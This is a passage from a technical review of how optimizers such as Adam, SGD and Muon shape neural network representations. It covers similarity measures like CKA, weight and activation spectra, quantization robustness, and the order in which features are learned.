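To calculate it, one feeds the same *n* inputs to both networks and records a layer's activations in a matrix, *X* for the first network and *Y* for the second. Each row is an input and each column is a neuron, and the two networks can have different numbers of neurons. The next step is to subtract the mean of each column, which is the "centred" part. Then one computes *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. The entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*, so *K* is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is inside the first network. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

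$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The word "kernel" refers to the option of replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity, which made little difference in most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments.

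Suppose two networks have two neurons each and produce these activations for four inputs.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| B | (−2, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

Network 2's activations are network 1's, rotated by 45 degrees and scaled up by √2 to keep the numbers whole. In network 1, the first neuron responds only to A and B and the second only to C and D, while in network 2 both neurons respond to all four inputs. But the dot product of A with itself is 4 in network 1 and 8 in network 2, that of C with itself is 1 in network 1 and 2 in network 2, and that of A with C is 0 in both. Every entry of *L* is twice the matching entry of *K*, so CKA is exactly 1.

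Kornblith and colleagues wanted their similarity measure, CKA, to ignore rotations and reflections of the activations, because reordering the neurons is a special case of these and shouldn't count as a difference. They also argued that gradient descent, started from suitably random weights, works the same way on rotated activations as on the originals. This second argument does not carry over to Adam. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates depend on the axes the neurons define, while the exact updates of SGD and Muon rotate with the gradient. Adam might therefore align features with individual neurons more or less than SGD does, and CKA could not detect the difference.

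### What CKA misses

If network 1 loses its second neuron, inputs C and D both become (0, 0), and no later layer can distinguish them. CKA between the damaged network and the original is still 0.97, because the directions in which activations vary most dominate the score. If the activations for A and B had been 10 and −10 instead of 2 and −2, CKA would have been 0.99995.

CKA can also be low when two networks compute the same function. If the second neuron's activations become ten times larger and the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by ten, the outputs don't change, but CKA falls to 0.28.

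Kornblith and colleagues gave this weight to large directions on purpose. They argue that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random starts tend to share their directions of greatest variation, and gradient descent learns fastest along such directions. They also prove that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, including the tenfold stretch, gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With 2,000 neurons and 1,000 images, such a measure would usually be useless.

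CKA has a milder version of this problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score for unrelated representations grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. Two layers of 1,000 neurons filled with independent random numbers score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

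The proposed remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, and to recompute the score many times. Let τ be the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the real score *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the same maximum must be taken for each shuffle.

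Shuffling gives the score expected for unrelated networks, but a study of optimizers also needs the score for two runs of the same optimizer. In one experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had average CKA scores of at least 0.89. In that setting, a score of 0.9 between an Adam model and an SGD model would be no evidence that the optimizer matters.

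### Stitching, neighbours and dictionaries of features

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers of network 1 and the late layers of network 2, freezes both, and trains a small, usually linear, layer to connect them. If the combined network performs almost as well as network 2, then network 1's layer contains the information that network 2's late layers need. Stitching gives the right answer in both examples above, since a linear layer can undo the tenfold stretch but can't recover a deleted neuron.

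However, the method tests only one direction at a time. The intact network's layer would work perfectly in the damaged network, but the damaged network's layer would fail in the intact one. The connecting layer also learns from data, so if it is too powerful, it may solve part of the task itself.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. For each input, it is the fraction of the *k* closest inputs that the two networks have in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that unrelated representations share *k*/(*n* − 1) of these neighbours on average, about 1% for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 inputs, however many neurons there are, so the measure is much less sensitive to width than CKA. It ignores exact distances, but rescaling can still change it. In network 1, the nearest neighbour of C is D, but after the tenfold stretch A and B are both closer.

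Researchers can compare individual features using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction corresponds to a recognizable concept. Researchers can train one on each of two language models, run the same text through both models, and pair the directions that are active on the same words.

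The features an autoencoder learns can also depend on its random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features can be reproduced, and it cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. A direction in one network with no match in the other may therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than the network. One control is to train two autoencoders on the same network and see how many of their features match. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several language models, which removes the need to match separate dictionaries, although the shared dictionary might still differ with another seed.

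### Adam and SGD over 4,000 epochs

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used CKA to track how networks' representations changed during training. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, an image transformer, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most runs lasted 4,000 epochs (passes over the data), continuing long after the networks had fitted their training examples. In some runs, 20% of the training labels were wrong. They compared each layer's representations of 2,048 test images across epochs.

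Many layers changed in distinct stages, slowly within each stage and faster between stages. The stages often matched three phases of training: the network first learned general features, then memorized mislabelled or unusual examples, and then kept changing after it had fitted all the training examples. The boundaries between stages were sharper with SGD than with Adam, and sharper in the transformer than in ResNet-18. Unlike ResNet-18's layers, the transformer's layers changed at nearly the same time, which Sharon and Dar attribute to the transformer's skip connections.

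The most specific optimizer effect appeared in the first layer of ResNet-18. Once Adam had fitted the training data, this layer's representation was closer to its random starting point than to its representation in the earlier epochs when test error was low. SGD did not produce this pattern. Sharon and Dar then raised Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01, which largely switches off the division by the gradient's size, and the pattern disappeared. It also disappeared in narrower networks where the division was still active, so the division seems necessary but not sufficient. Changing ε gives better evidence than comparing Adam with SGD because it changes only one setting of one optimizer. But a larger ε also makes Adam's steps smaller, so slower training might explain part of the result.

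CKA for the first layer was high throughout training, so it was unclear how much the layer had changed. Sharon and Dar therefore used a second measure. They trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations at each epoch and checked how often the classifiers from two epochs agreed on 2,500 points from each of 500 planes through the space of images. This agreement varied more than CKA did, which suggests that CKA had missed changes relevant to the task. The second measure also showed that the return towards the random start was temporary.

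None of this establishes that the representations learned with Adam and SGD differ by more than chance. Sharon and Dar computed CKA directly between networks trained with Adam and with SGD, but they found it hard to draw significant insights from the results and instead compared each optimizer's pattern over time. They report no repeated runs with different seeds, so we can't tell whether an Adam network differs more from an SGD network than from another Adam network. They also did not match the networks' losses.

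*Frankenstein Optimizer* (2025) reports a smaller result from transfer learning, where training starts from an already trained image network. Networks trained with Adam or RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam) moved further from the original representation, as measured by CKA. The paper proposes a competing optimizer, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### The evidence that networks converge

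Other researchers emphasize how similar trained networks are. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could identify the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts. They also found that wider networks had more similar representations, and that early layers were similar even when the networks were trained on different datasets.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews many results in which different networks learned similar representations. Bansal and colleagues (2021) used stitching and reported that networks trained with human labels and networks trained without them learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models grow and improve, even vision models and language models converge towards a shared statistical model of reality.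 There is also evidence from outputs, as two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Gröger and colleagues retested the Platonic hypothesis with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, which looks like strong convergence. Calibration reduced it to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with scale. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly found that agreement between models weakened as the test required a closer numerical match.

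Similar representations don't seem to be inevitable either. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), ordinary reruns of a language model had high CKA with each other, but adding an objective that penalized CKA made it low. As with the adversarial network of Liu and colleagues, an unusual objective can lead to solutions that ordinary training doesn't reach.

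Simon and colleagues are optimistic that differently trained models converge on similar representations, but in what sense the representations are similar is one of the ten open problems they list. They ask which measures of similarity are stable across training methods and how wide a range of networks converges. A vision model and a language model can be much more alike than chance and still be very different, so two language models can easily meet that standard and still differ because of their optimizers.

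### Adam and Muon in language models

Few studies appear to have used similarity measures to directly compare language models trained with Adam and Muon. In the most relevant one, *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with six optimizers, including Adam, Muon and Soap, a relative of Shampoo. At each size, the models started from the same weights and received the same data in the same order, so the comparison is at matched budget. Each optimizer had its own tuned learning rate.

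Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with different optimizers produced very similar outputs. After 10,000 training steps, they compared the 124-million-parameter Adam and Muon models on 20,480 batches of held-out text. The losses differed by a nearly constant 0.07, so text that was hard for one model was also hard for the other. They measured this similarity with a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of losses differ only by a constant. For all five optimizers compared with Adam, the coefficient rose above 0.95 after about 2,000 steps, even in the worst of ten random seeds. It stayed below 0.95 when the models learned from different sources, such as web text and computer code, even if both used Adam, so the data mattered much more than the optimizer in this test.

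However, each of these losses is an average over a batch, so it can hide differences on particular words. The agreement was also weaker on unfamiliar text. In a test that changed both the attention mechanism and the optimizer, it was lower on academic papers and code than on web text and did not clearly emerge on random token sequences.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the models' hidden states and found what seems like the opposite result. The cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) between the Adam model's hidden states and those of the other models fell during training. They interpret this as evidence that different optimizers learn distinct features, but the evidence is weak. In the four-input example, the cosine similarity between the two networks is only 0.71 for every input, and a 90-degree rotation would make it zero while CKA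 stayed at 1. The shared starting weights make the neurons comparable at first, but training could rotate the representations apart without changing what they contain. CKA or stitching would help settle this, as would the cosine similarity between two Adam runs that started from the same weights but received the data in different orders.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that activations were much sparser in models trained with AdamW than in models trained with Muon, which hints that part of the difference concerns individual neurons. Rotation changes sparsity, as in the example, where half of network 1's activations are zero and none of network 2's are. Two models could therefore differ in sparsity and still have a CKA of 1. Sparse autoencoders or controlled tasks could test whether the sparser neurons also represent different concepts. One such task is the toy task in *To Use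 or not to Use Muon* (2026), on which SGD found a shared representation and Muon did not.

### Which measure supports which claim

| Measure | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Losses or predictions, input by input | The networks behave alike on the tested inputs | Behaviour on other inputs, and everything internal |
| CKA, calibrated | The largest directions have the same geometry | Small directions and individual neurons |
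| Nearest-neighbour overlap | The networks group similar inputs together | Exact distances |
| Stitching | One layer contains what the other network needs | Whether the reverse is true |
| Matched autoencoder features | The networks share individual features | Whether unmatched features are real differences |
| Cosine similarity | Activations match neuron by neuron | Whether a low score is more than a rotation |

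To test whether the choice of optimizer changes the representation, one could train several models with Adam and several with Muon to the same held-out loss, then compare the average similarity of mixed pairs with that of same-optimizer pairs. If Adam–Adam and Muon–Muon pairs both averaged 0.93 on calibrated CKA and mixed pairs averaged 0.85, with little spread, the optimizer would have changed the geometry of the representation. One would still have to test the models' behaviour to find out whether that change affects it.

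## What weight and activation spectra reveal about training settings

The singular values of a weight matrix describe a single network and can be computed from its weights alone, whereas CKA and stitching compare two networks on a set of inputs. Training settings change the singular values, but inferring the settings from those values is harder.

### From a random bulk to outliers and heavy tails

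Before training, a weight matrix usually contains independent random numbers, and random-matrix theory predicts its spectrum closely. Let *W* have *N* rows and *M* columns, with *N* ≥ *M*, and entries of variance *s*². The eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, which are the squared singular values of *W* divided by *N*, then fill the interval

$$s^2\left(1-\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; s^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

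with almost none outside it. Researchers call this the bulk. A 768-by-768 matrix (768 is the width of the smallest GPT-2 model) whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has singular values between 0 and about 1.11. Its stable rank is about 192 and its effective rank about 466, so a matrix that has learned nothing already spreads its strength over many directions.

Training adds learned directions to this random matrix, but weak ones don't produce a visible outlier in its spectrum. In the example, a single added direction of strength *r* produces a singular value outside the bulk only if *r* is above about 0.55, and that outlier appears near *r* + 0.31/*r*. A direction of strength 0.5 produces no outlier, while one of strength 2 produces one at about 2.15. After long training, there are often so many strong directions that the bulk no longer has a clear edge, and the density of eigenvalues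 falls off slowly in a heavy tail.

### Heavy-tailed self-regularization

Martin and Mahoney built a theory on this pattern, called heavy-tailed self-regularization. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) summarizes it. For each layer, one computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix *W*ᵀ*W* and fits a power law to the upper part of their density:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad x_{\min} \le \lambda \le x_{\max}.$$

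A smaller α means a heavier tail. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) describes the fit and uses α as a quality score for each layer. Here *x*max is the largest eigenvalue and *x*min is the point where the power law starts. If one ignores the upper limit, the maximum-likelihood estimate from the *k* eigenvalues above *x*min is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/x_{\min})}.$$

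According to the theory, α indicates how well a network generalizes, even when no test data are available. *Heavy-Tailed Universality* reports that nearly all large pretrained networks have heavy-tailed layers and that smaller exponents go with better generalization. Martin and Mahoney's software, WeightWatcher, computes α for each layer. In the usual reading, given in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), an α between 2 and 4 indicates a well-regularized layer, below 2 indicates overfitting, and above 4 indicates a layer that is undertrained and close to random.

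When the tail is short, a single eigenvalue can change the fitted exponent considerably. If the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, with *x*min = 1, the estimate is 2.9, which counts as well regularized. Without the largest eigenvalue it is 4.1, which counts as undertrained. Real layers have hundreds of eigenvalues, so a single one matters less, but *x*min still matters, and researchers choose it in different ways. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), for example, estimates the tail from a fixed number of eigenvalues equal to half the size of the matrix. The formula also returns an exponent when the eigenvalues don't follow a power law. *Greedy Ordering* mentions one alternative, a power law with an exponential cut-off, which can be hard to distinguish from a pure power law over a short range.

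The correlation between α and accuracy is better supported than a causal link, because networks that differ in α usually also differ in size, data and training length, any of which could explain their accuracy. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) adds that heavy-tailed spectra can arise either from strong correlations between weights, as the theory assumes, or from training noise that gives individual weights heavy-tailed distributions. In the second case, a heavy tail might reflect the noise more than what the network learned.

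An intervention would be better evidence. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization* trained small image classifiers with penalties that push the spectrum towards heavier tails, and compared these penalties with weight decay and with a penalty on the largest singular value. The last comparison matters because a penalty on the tail can also change the largest singular values, which might themselves affect accuracy.

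### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

The learning rate determines how far the weights move from their random start. With a very small learning rate and few steps, learned directions stay below the threshold and the spectrum still looks like the random bulk. The learning rate also affects activations. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained language models with six optimizers at a range of learning rates. With all six, a higher learning rate increased the ratio of the largest activation to the median in the input to the last linear layer.

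Smaller batches can produce heavier tails because their gradients are noisier. The mechanism in *Multiplicative noise* is easiest to see with one weight in a least-squares problem. Let *w* be its distance from the optimum. Each step multiplies *w* by 1 − η*h*, where *h* is the curvature on the example drawn, and adds a small bounded random shift. Suppose that the factor is 0.5 for half of the examples and −1.2 for the rest. The weight shrinks towards the optimum in the long run, but an unlucky series of draws can throw it far away. The chance that |*w*| exceeds a large value *x* falls off as *x*^(−κ), where κ solves

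$$\mathbb{E}\,|1-\eta h|^{\kappa} = 1.$$

This gives κ ≈ 3.6. Averaging over batches of two raises κ to about 7.6, which makes extreme values much rarer. Halving the learning rate instead changes the factors to 0.75 and −0.1, so no draw can magnify *w* and the heavy tail disappears. A lighter tail can therefore result from either a larger batch or a lower learning rate. However, *Multiplicative noise* proves its results for the distribution of the weights and leaves extending them to singular values as an open problem.

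Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same factor at each step, so by itself it leaves the stable rank unchanged. But the gradient keeps rebuilding the directions that lower the loss, while the random initial weights fade. If decay shrinks the random part to 37% of its original size, as in the earlier example with PyTorch's defaults, the bulk of the 768-by-768 matrix's singular values extends up to 0.41 instead of 1.11. Learned directions then account for a larger share of the total, which tends to lower the stable rank. With Muon, decay also limits the largest singular value. An exact Muon step adds at most η to it and decay removes a fraction ηλ of it, so over a long run that value cannot stay above 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1.

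### The spectra of AdamW and Muon models

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports the clearest measured difference between optimizers. It trained GPT-2-small models of about 123 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of web text with AdamW and Muon, using a learning rate of 0.003 and weight decay of 0.1 for both. The average stable rank across all linear layers was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon.

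The proposed explanation is that Muon's final weights end up closer to full rank because they accumulate updates that each have nearly full rank. This is plausible but incomplete, because full-rank updates can add up to a low-rank matrix. For example, the updates with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (0, −1) both have two equal singular values, but their sum has rows (2, 0), (0, 0) and rank one. If training pushes one direction consistently and the others back and forth, then after *T* steps the total grows in proportion to *T* in the first direction but only to about √*T* in the others. The singular values of Muon's summed updates therefore stay comparatively even only if many directions receive consistent pushes. Muon makes this easier because a direction with a small but steady gradient gets a full-sized push at every step.

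The size of the gap also depends on the measure. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports a second measure, the sum of the singular values divided by √(*n*Σσᵢ²), which equals 1 when all *n* values are equal. It was 0.837 for AdamW and 0.875 for Muon, a much smaller gap than in stable rank. Stable rank divides by the square of the largest singular value, so part of its gap may come from AdamW models having one particularly strong direction in each layer.

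Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the whole spectrum during training in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained 160-million-parameter models with ten random seeds and focused on the matrices thought to store facts, which are the value and output matrices of attention and the feed-forward layers. For each matrix they computed the normalized spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, divided by log *n*, where *n* is the number of nonzero singular values. It is 1 when all singular values are equal and close to 0 when one direction dominates. They also measured the effective rank, the share of the total in the top ten directions, and the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles of the squared singular values.

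By these measures, Muon's spectra were more even than Adam's from the start of training and hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's fluctuated during training and depended strongly on the seed. Wang and colleagues switched off weight decay for both optimizers, so it can't explain the difference. They link the even spectra to Muon's better learning of rare facts.

The losses in these studies were not matched. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the Muon model had a much lower loss than the Adam model after 10,000 steps (3.57 versus 3.92). The difference in spectra could therefore partly reflect how far training had progressed, but it appeared so early in training that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stupariu and Manolache found the same pattern in quite different networks, which process three-dimensional shapes and have built-in symmetries. Muon gave higher stable and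 effective ranks in both weights and representations, but the Muon models also performed better.

Wang and colleagues interpret even spectra as a sign of richer features, but the spectrum alone doesn't establish this, because an untrained 768-by-768 matrix already has a normalized entropy of about 0.92. Heavy-tailed self-regularization tends towards the opposite interpretation, that a spectrum close to random indicates a poorly trained layer. Yet in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, the Muon model had both the more even spectrum and the lower loss. The study did not fit α, so its result does not directly refute that interpretation, but a threshold learned from networks trained with SGD or Adam may not suit networks trained with Muon.

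### Why AdamW's activations are sparser

The optimizer also affects how evenly a layer's activations spread over its neurons. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* measures this for an activation vector *x* of length *d* by

$$\frac{\|x\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2},$$

the sum of the absolute values divided by √*d* times the Euclidean length. Lower values mean sparser activations. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1 and (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.5, although both have length 2. In models trained for 4,000 steps, the greater sparsity of AdamW's activations was clearest in those entering each layer.

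The proposed explanation uses the norm behind each optimizer. An induced norm measures how much a matrix can stretch its input when one norm measures the input and another measures the output:

$$\|W\|_{\alpha,\beta} = \max_{x\ne 0}\frac{\|Wx\|_\beta}{\|x\|_\alpha}.$$

Here α denotes a choice of norm, not the power-law exponent. Muon's spectral norm is the case α = β = 2. The infinity norm of sign descent, and approximately of Adam, is the case α = 1 and β = ∞. The argument is that, because ‖*Wx*‖_β is at most ‖*W*‖_{α,β} times ‖*x*‖_α, the optimizer indirectly regularizes a layer's input in the α norm. Penalizing the sum of absolute values is a well-known way to obtain sparse solutions, so α = 1 should give sparse inputs.

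The inequality does not prove this, because it limits the output for a given input but does not force the input to be small or sparse. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* assumes the effect in its theory of forgetting and supports it with an experiment that added two optimizers, one for α = β = 1 and one for α = β = ∞. Inputs were sparser for the optimizers with α = 1, and outputs were sparser for the one with β = 1, as predicted.

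The paper's appendix swaps the formulas for the two norms in these extra tests and derives the updates from the swapped versions. By the paper's own definition, the norm with α = β = 1 is the largest column sum of absolute values, and the norm with α = β = ∞ is the largest row sum. If the experiment used the updates as printed, its labels are swapped too, and the results count against the explanation. The error doesn't affect the contrast between AdamW and Muon.

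Another reason to expect sparsity is that Adam's updates, unlike exact Muon's, depend on the axes defined by the neurons. The earlier gradient with rows (3, 1), (1, 3) has a sign update of rank one. Rotating the axes to align with the gradient's two singular directions turns it into (4, 0), (0, 2), whose sign update is the identity and pushes both directions equally. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer model: sign descent learned all facts evenly when their vectors used separate coordinates, but could learn very unevenly when the vectors overlapped. Training with Adam may therefore tend to concentrate features in a few coordinates.

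### Outlier activations and 4-bit quantization

Some coordinates in large language models have activations far larger than the rest. These outliers increase the error from quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. A common 4-bit method divides a row of numbers by its largest absolute value, multiplies by 7 and rounds to whole numbers. For the row 0.3, −0.5, 0.8, 1, the values it can store are 0.14 apart, so rounding does little damage. If the last number were 20, they would be 2.9 apart and the other three numbers would become zero.

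Muon models have denser activations, so one would expect them to lose less accuracy when quantized. Vlassis and colleagues tested this on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in one of the few comparisons at matched validation loss. The table gives the largest models' average accuracy, in percent, on three question-answering tests. The middle column compares models at matched loss, and the other two at matched budget.

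| Optimizer | Full precision | Quantized after training | Trained with 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.93 | 62.51 | 66.82 |
| Muon | 69.19 | 47.75 | 67.08 |
| Shampoo | 68.16 | 63.88 | 67.34 |

Muon produced the best model at full precision but by far the worst after quantization, when its test loss rose to 9.7, compared with 3.8 for AdamW. The effect seems to depend on model size, because Muon did slightly better than AdamW after quantization at 50 and 125 million parameters. Matching models at a common loss may also have favoured slower optimizers, since a faster one can reach that loss earlier in its learning-rate schedule. Still, a gap of 15 points is hard to attribute to the schedule alone. The gap almost disappeared when training included the rounding, so using Muon does not inevitably make a model fragile under quantization.

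The size of the outliers did not predict the damage. Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation and Shampoo had the highest, yet Shampoo's models lost the least. To explain this, Vlassis and colleagues write *R*ₗ for the squared relative error in the activations after layer *l*, and split it exactly into

$$R_l = A_l + B_l + C_l,$$

where *A*ₗ is error inherited from earlier layers, *B*ₗ is error that rounding adds in this layer and *C*ₗ is their interaction. Outliers mainly affect *B*ₗ, but *A*ₗ made up nearly all of the total. What matters more is the gain *A*ₗ/*R*ₗ₋₁, the factor by which a layer magnifies the error it receives. In linear layers, Muon had the highest gain, and AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest.

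One possible reason is stable rank. A layer with *n* inputs multiplies the squared length of a randomly directed error by σ₁² × srank/*n* on average. A layer with an even spectrum therefore magnifies random errors almost as much as any other input, while one with an uneven spectrum mostly magnifies inputs along its top directions. With the GPT-2 averages and equal largest singular values, Muon's layers would magnify random error about 1.7 times as much as AdamW's. This can't be the full explanation, because Shampoo also tends to even out its updates, yet its models had low gain.

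Other studies disagree about Muon's outliers and how it affects quantization:

- *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found less extreme activations with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, and connected this to smaller rounding errors. But it compared fine-tuned models, using a method (LoRA) that adds only a small low-rank change to the pretrained weights. The weight distributions were nearly identical.
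- *S2D* (2026) found large outliers with both AdamW and Muon in an image encoder, SigLIP-2. The problem grew with the scale and length of AdamW pretraining. A form of weight decay aimed at particular singular values reduced the outliers substantially.
- *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with Muon, that did much better at 4 bits than a comparison model trained with Adam. Its designers had also changed the normalization and the embeddings, so the optimizer's share of the improvement is unknown.

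Architecture and scaling can matter at least as much as the optimizer. *μnit Scaling* (2025) compared two ways of scaling a network's weights and learning rates in models of up to 13 billion parameters. At every size, outliers appeared in the inputs to the blocks under the standard method but not under the alternative. Outliers in a model therefore don't prove that it was trained with AdamW.

### Recovering the settings from the weights

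In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of whether training settings can be inferred from a trained network. They trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, including the dataset, batch size, initialization and optimizer (Adam, RMSProp or SGD with momentum). They then trained other networks, called meta-classifiers, to predict a setting from a classifier's weights alone, and tested them on held-out classifiers. In one experiment, all the classifiers had the same architecture, with 2,000 used to train the meta-classifiers and 1,000 to test them.

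The meta-classifiers predicted the optimizer, initialization, activation function and dataset fairly accurately, but did poorly on batch size. Even with only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, a meta-classifier could recover a lot about the settings. A simple linear method given summary statistics for each layer, such as means and percentiles, was nearly as accurate as the deep meta-classifiers on some settings, including the optimizer.

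Most of the information about the optimizer was in the biases of the convolutional layers rather than the weight matrices, which limits what the result implies for weight spectra and for language models, many of which have no biases. The classifiers also differed in performance, and the optimizer was among the settings that affected accuracy most. A meta-classifier may therefore have recognized how well a network was trained, rather than an effect of the optimizer that would remain at matched loss. The held-out networks came from the same random mixture of settings as the rest, so the test provides little evidence about models trained in an unfamiliar way.

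Later work has mostly kept to small networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists collections of trained models that vary the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay, but the largest collections contain networks with only three convolutional layers. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticizes a collection of larger ResNet-18 models for varying only the random seed, and introduces collections with varied hyperparameters and up to 86 million parameters per model. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025), simple weight statistics partly predicted loss curvature and CKA similarity for held-out ResNet-18 models, but these are properties of the trained network, not the settings that produced it.

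With language models, researchers have tried harder to recover the training data than the optimizer. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportion of training data from each source, with an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-small. *The Reference Matters* (2026) predicts only coarse attributes of public models from their weights, and only for models whose lineage is known. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) assumes that the optimizer, the number of steps and the weights before fine-tuning are already known.

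A similar test for Muon and AdamW would need many language models trained with each optimizer at several learning rates, weight decay levels and training lengths, with some models held out. No such test seems to have been published. The gap between stable ranks of 66 and 115 looks large enough to separate the two optimizers when all other settings are the same. But a stable rank of 90 in an unknown model could come from Muon with strong weight decay or AdamW with weak decay.

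## Which features are learned: simple, shared or spurious

Training data often contain several features that predict the right answer. Most photographs of water birds, for example, also show water, so a network can fit them using either the bird or the water. The optimizer can affect which features a network uses, because with some optimizers the network learns features roughly in order of strength, while with others it learns them all at about the same rate.

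Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to reach simple solutions when more complicated ones fit about as well. For example, a network may separate two classes with a straight line when a bent line would fit the training data equally well. Shared structure is a rule that several tasks have in common. A model that adds numbers written as digits and numbers written as words could learn addition once or learn a separate procedure for each. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model, such as the water behind a waterbird in a photo.

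Spurious features are often simple, but they can also be complex. For example, a water background is easier to recognize than a type of bird. Simplicity bias can therefore make a network rely on a spurious feature or keep it from relying on one, depending on how simple the feature is.

### Why gradient descent learns strong directions first

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović and Ranganath explain the order of learning with a two-layer linear network, which computes *VUx* from an input *x*. The network has no activation functions, so a single matrix could replace *V* and *U*, but training the two matrices differs from training one.

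The data define a target matrix, and each of its singular values *s* measures how strongly one direction in the inputs predicts one direction in the outputs. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the weights start tiny and aligned with these directions. Each direction then learns independently of the others. If *u* and *v* are the two layers' weights along a direction, the network's own strength in that direction is σ = *uv*, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

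$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv).$$

Each layer's speed is proportional to the other layer's weight, so almost nothing happens at first. As one weight grows, it speeds up the other. When *u* and *v* are equal, the equations combine into

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma\,(s-\sigma).$$

The strength σ therefore grows exponentially at a rate of about 2*s*, then levels off at *s*. For example, if two directions have target strengths of 4 and 1 and both start from 0.001, then at time 2 the strong direction is at 3.998 and the weak one is at 0.05, so the network is practically a rank-one matrix. The weak direction reaches 0.99 at about time 6.

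The loss hardly falls while the weak direction is still growing, because the weights are near a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the right change to the weights would still lower the loss. With more directions, the process repeats and the rank rises gradually.

Spectral descent is Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum, so *u* and *v* both grow at speed one until their product reaches the target:

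$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

Both directions have the same strength until time 1, when the weak one is finished, and the strong one finishes at time 2. The network has rank two from the start, and it completes the weaker direction first. (The two methods' clocks are not comparable, only the order in which they learn.)

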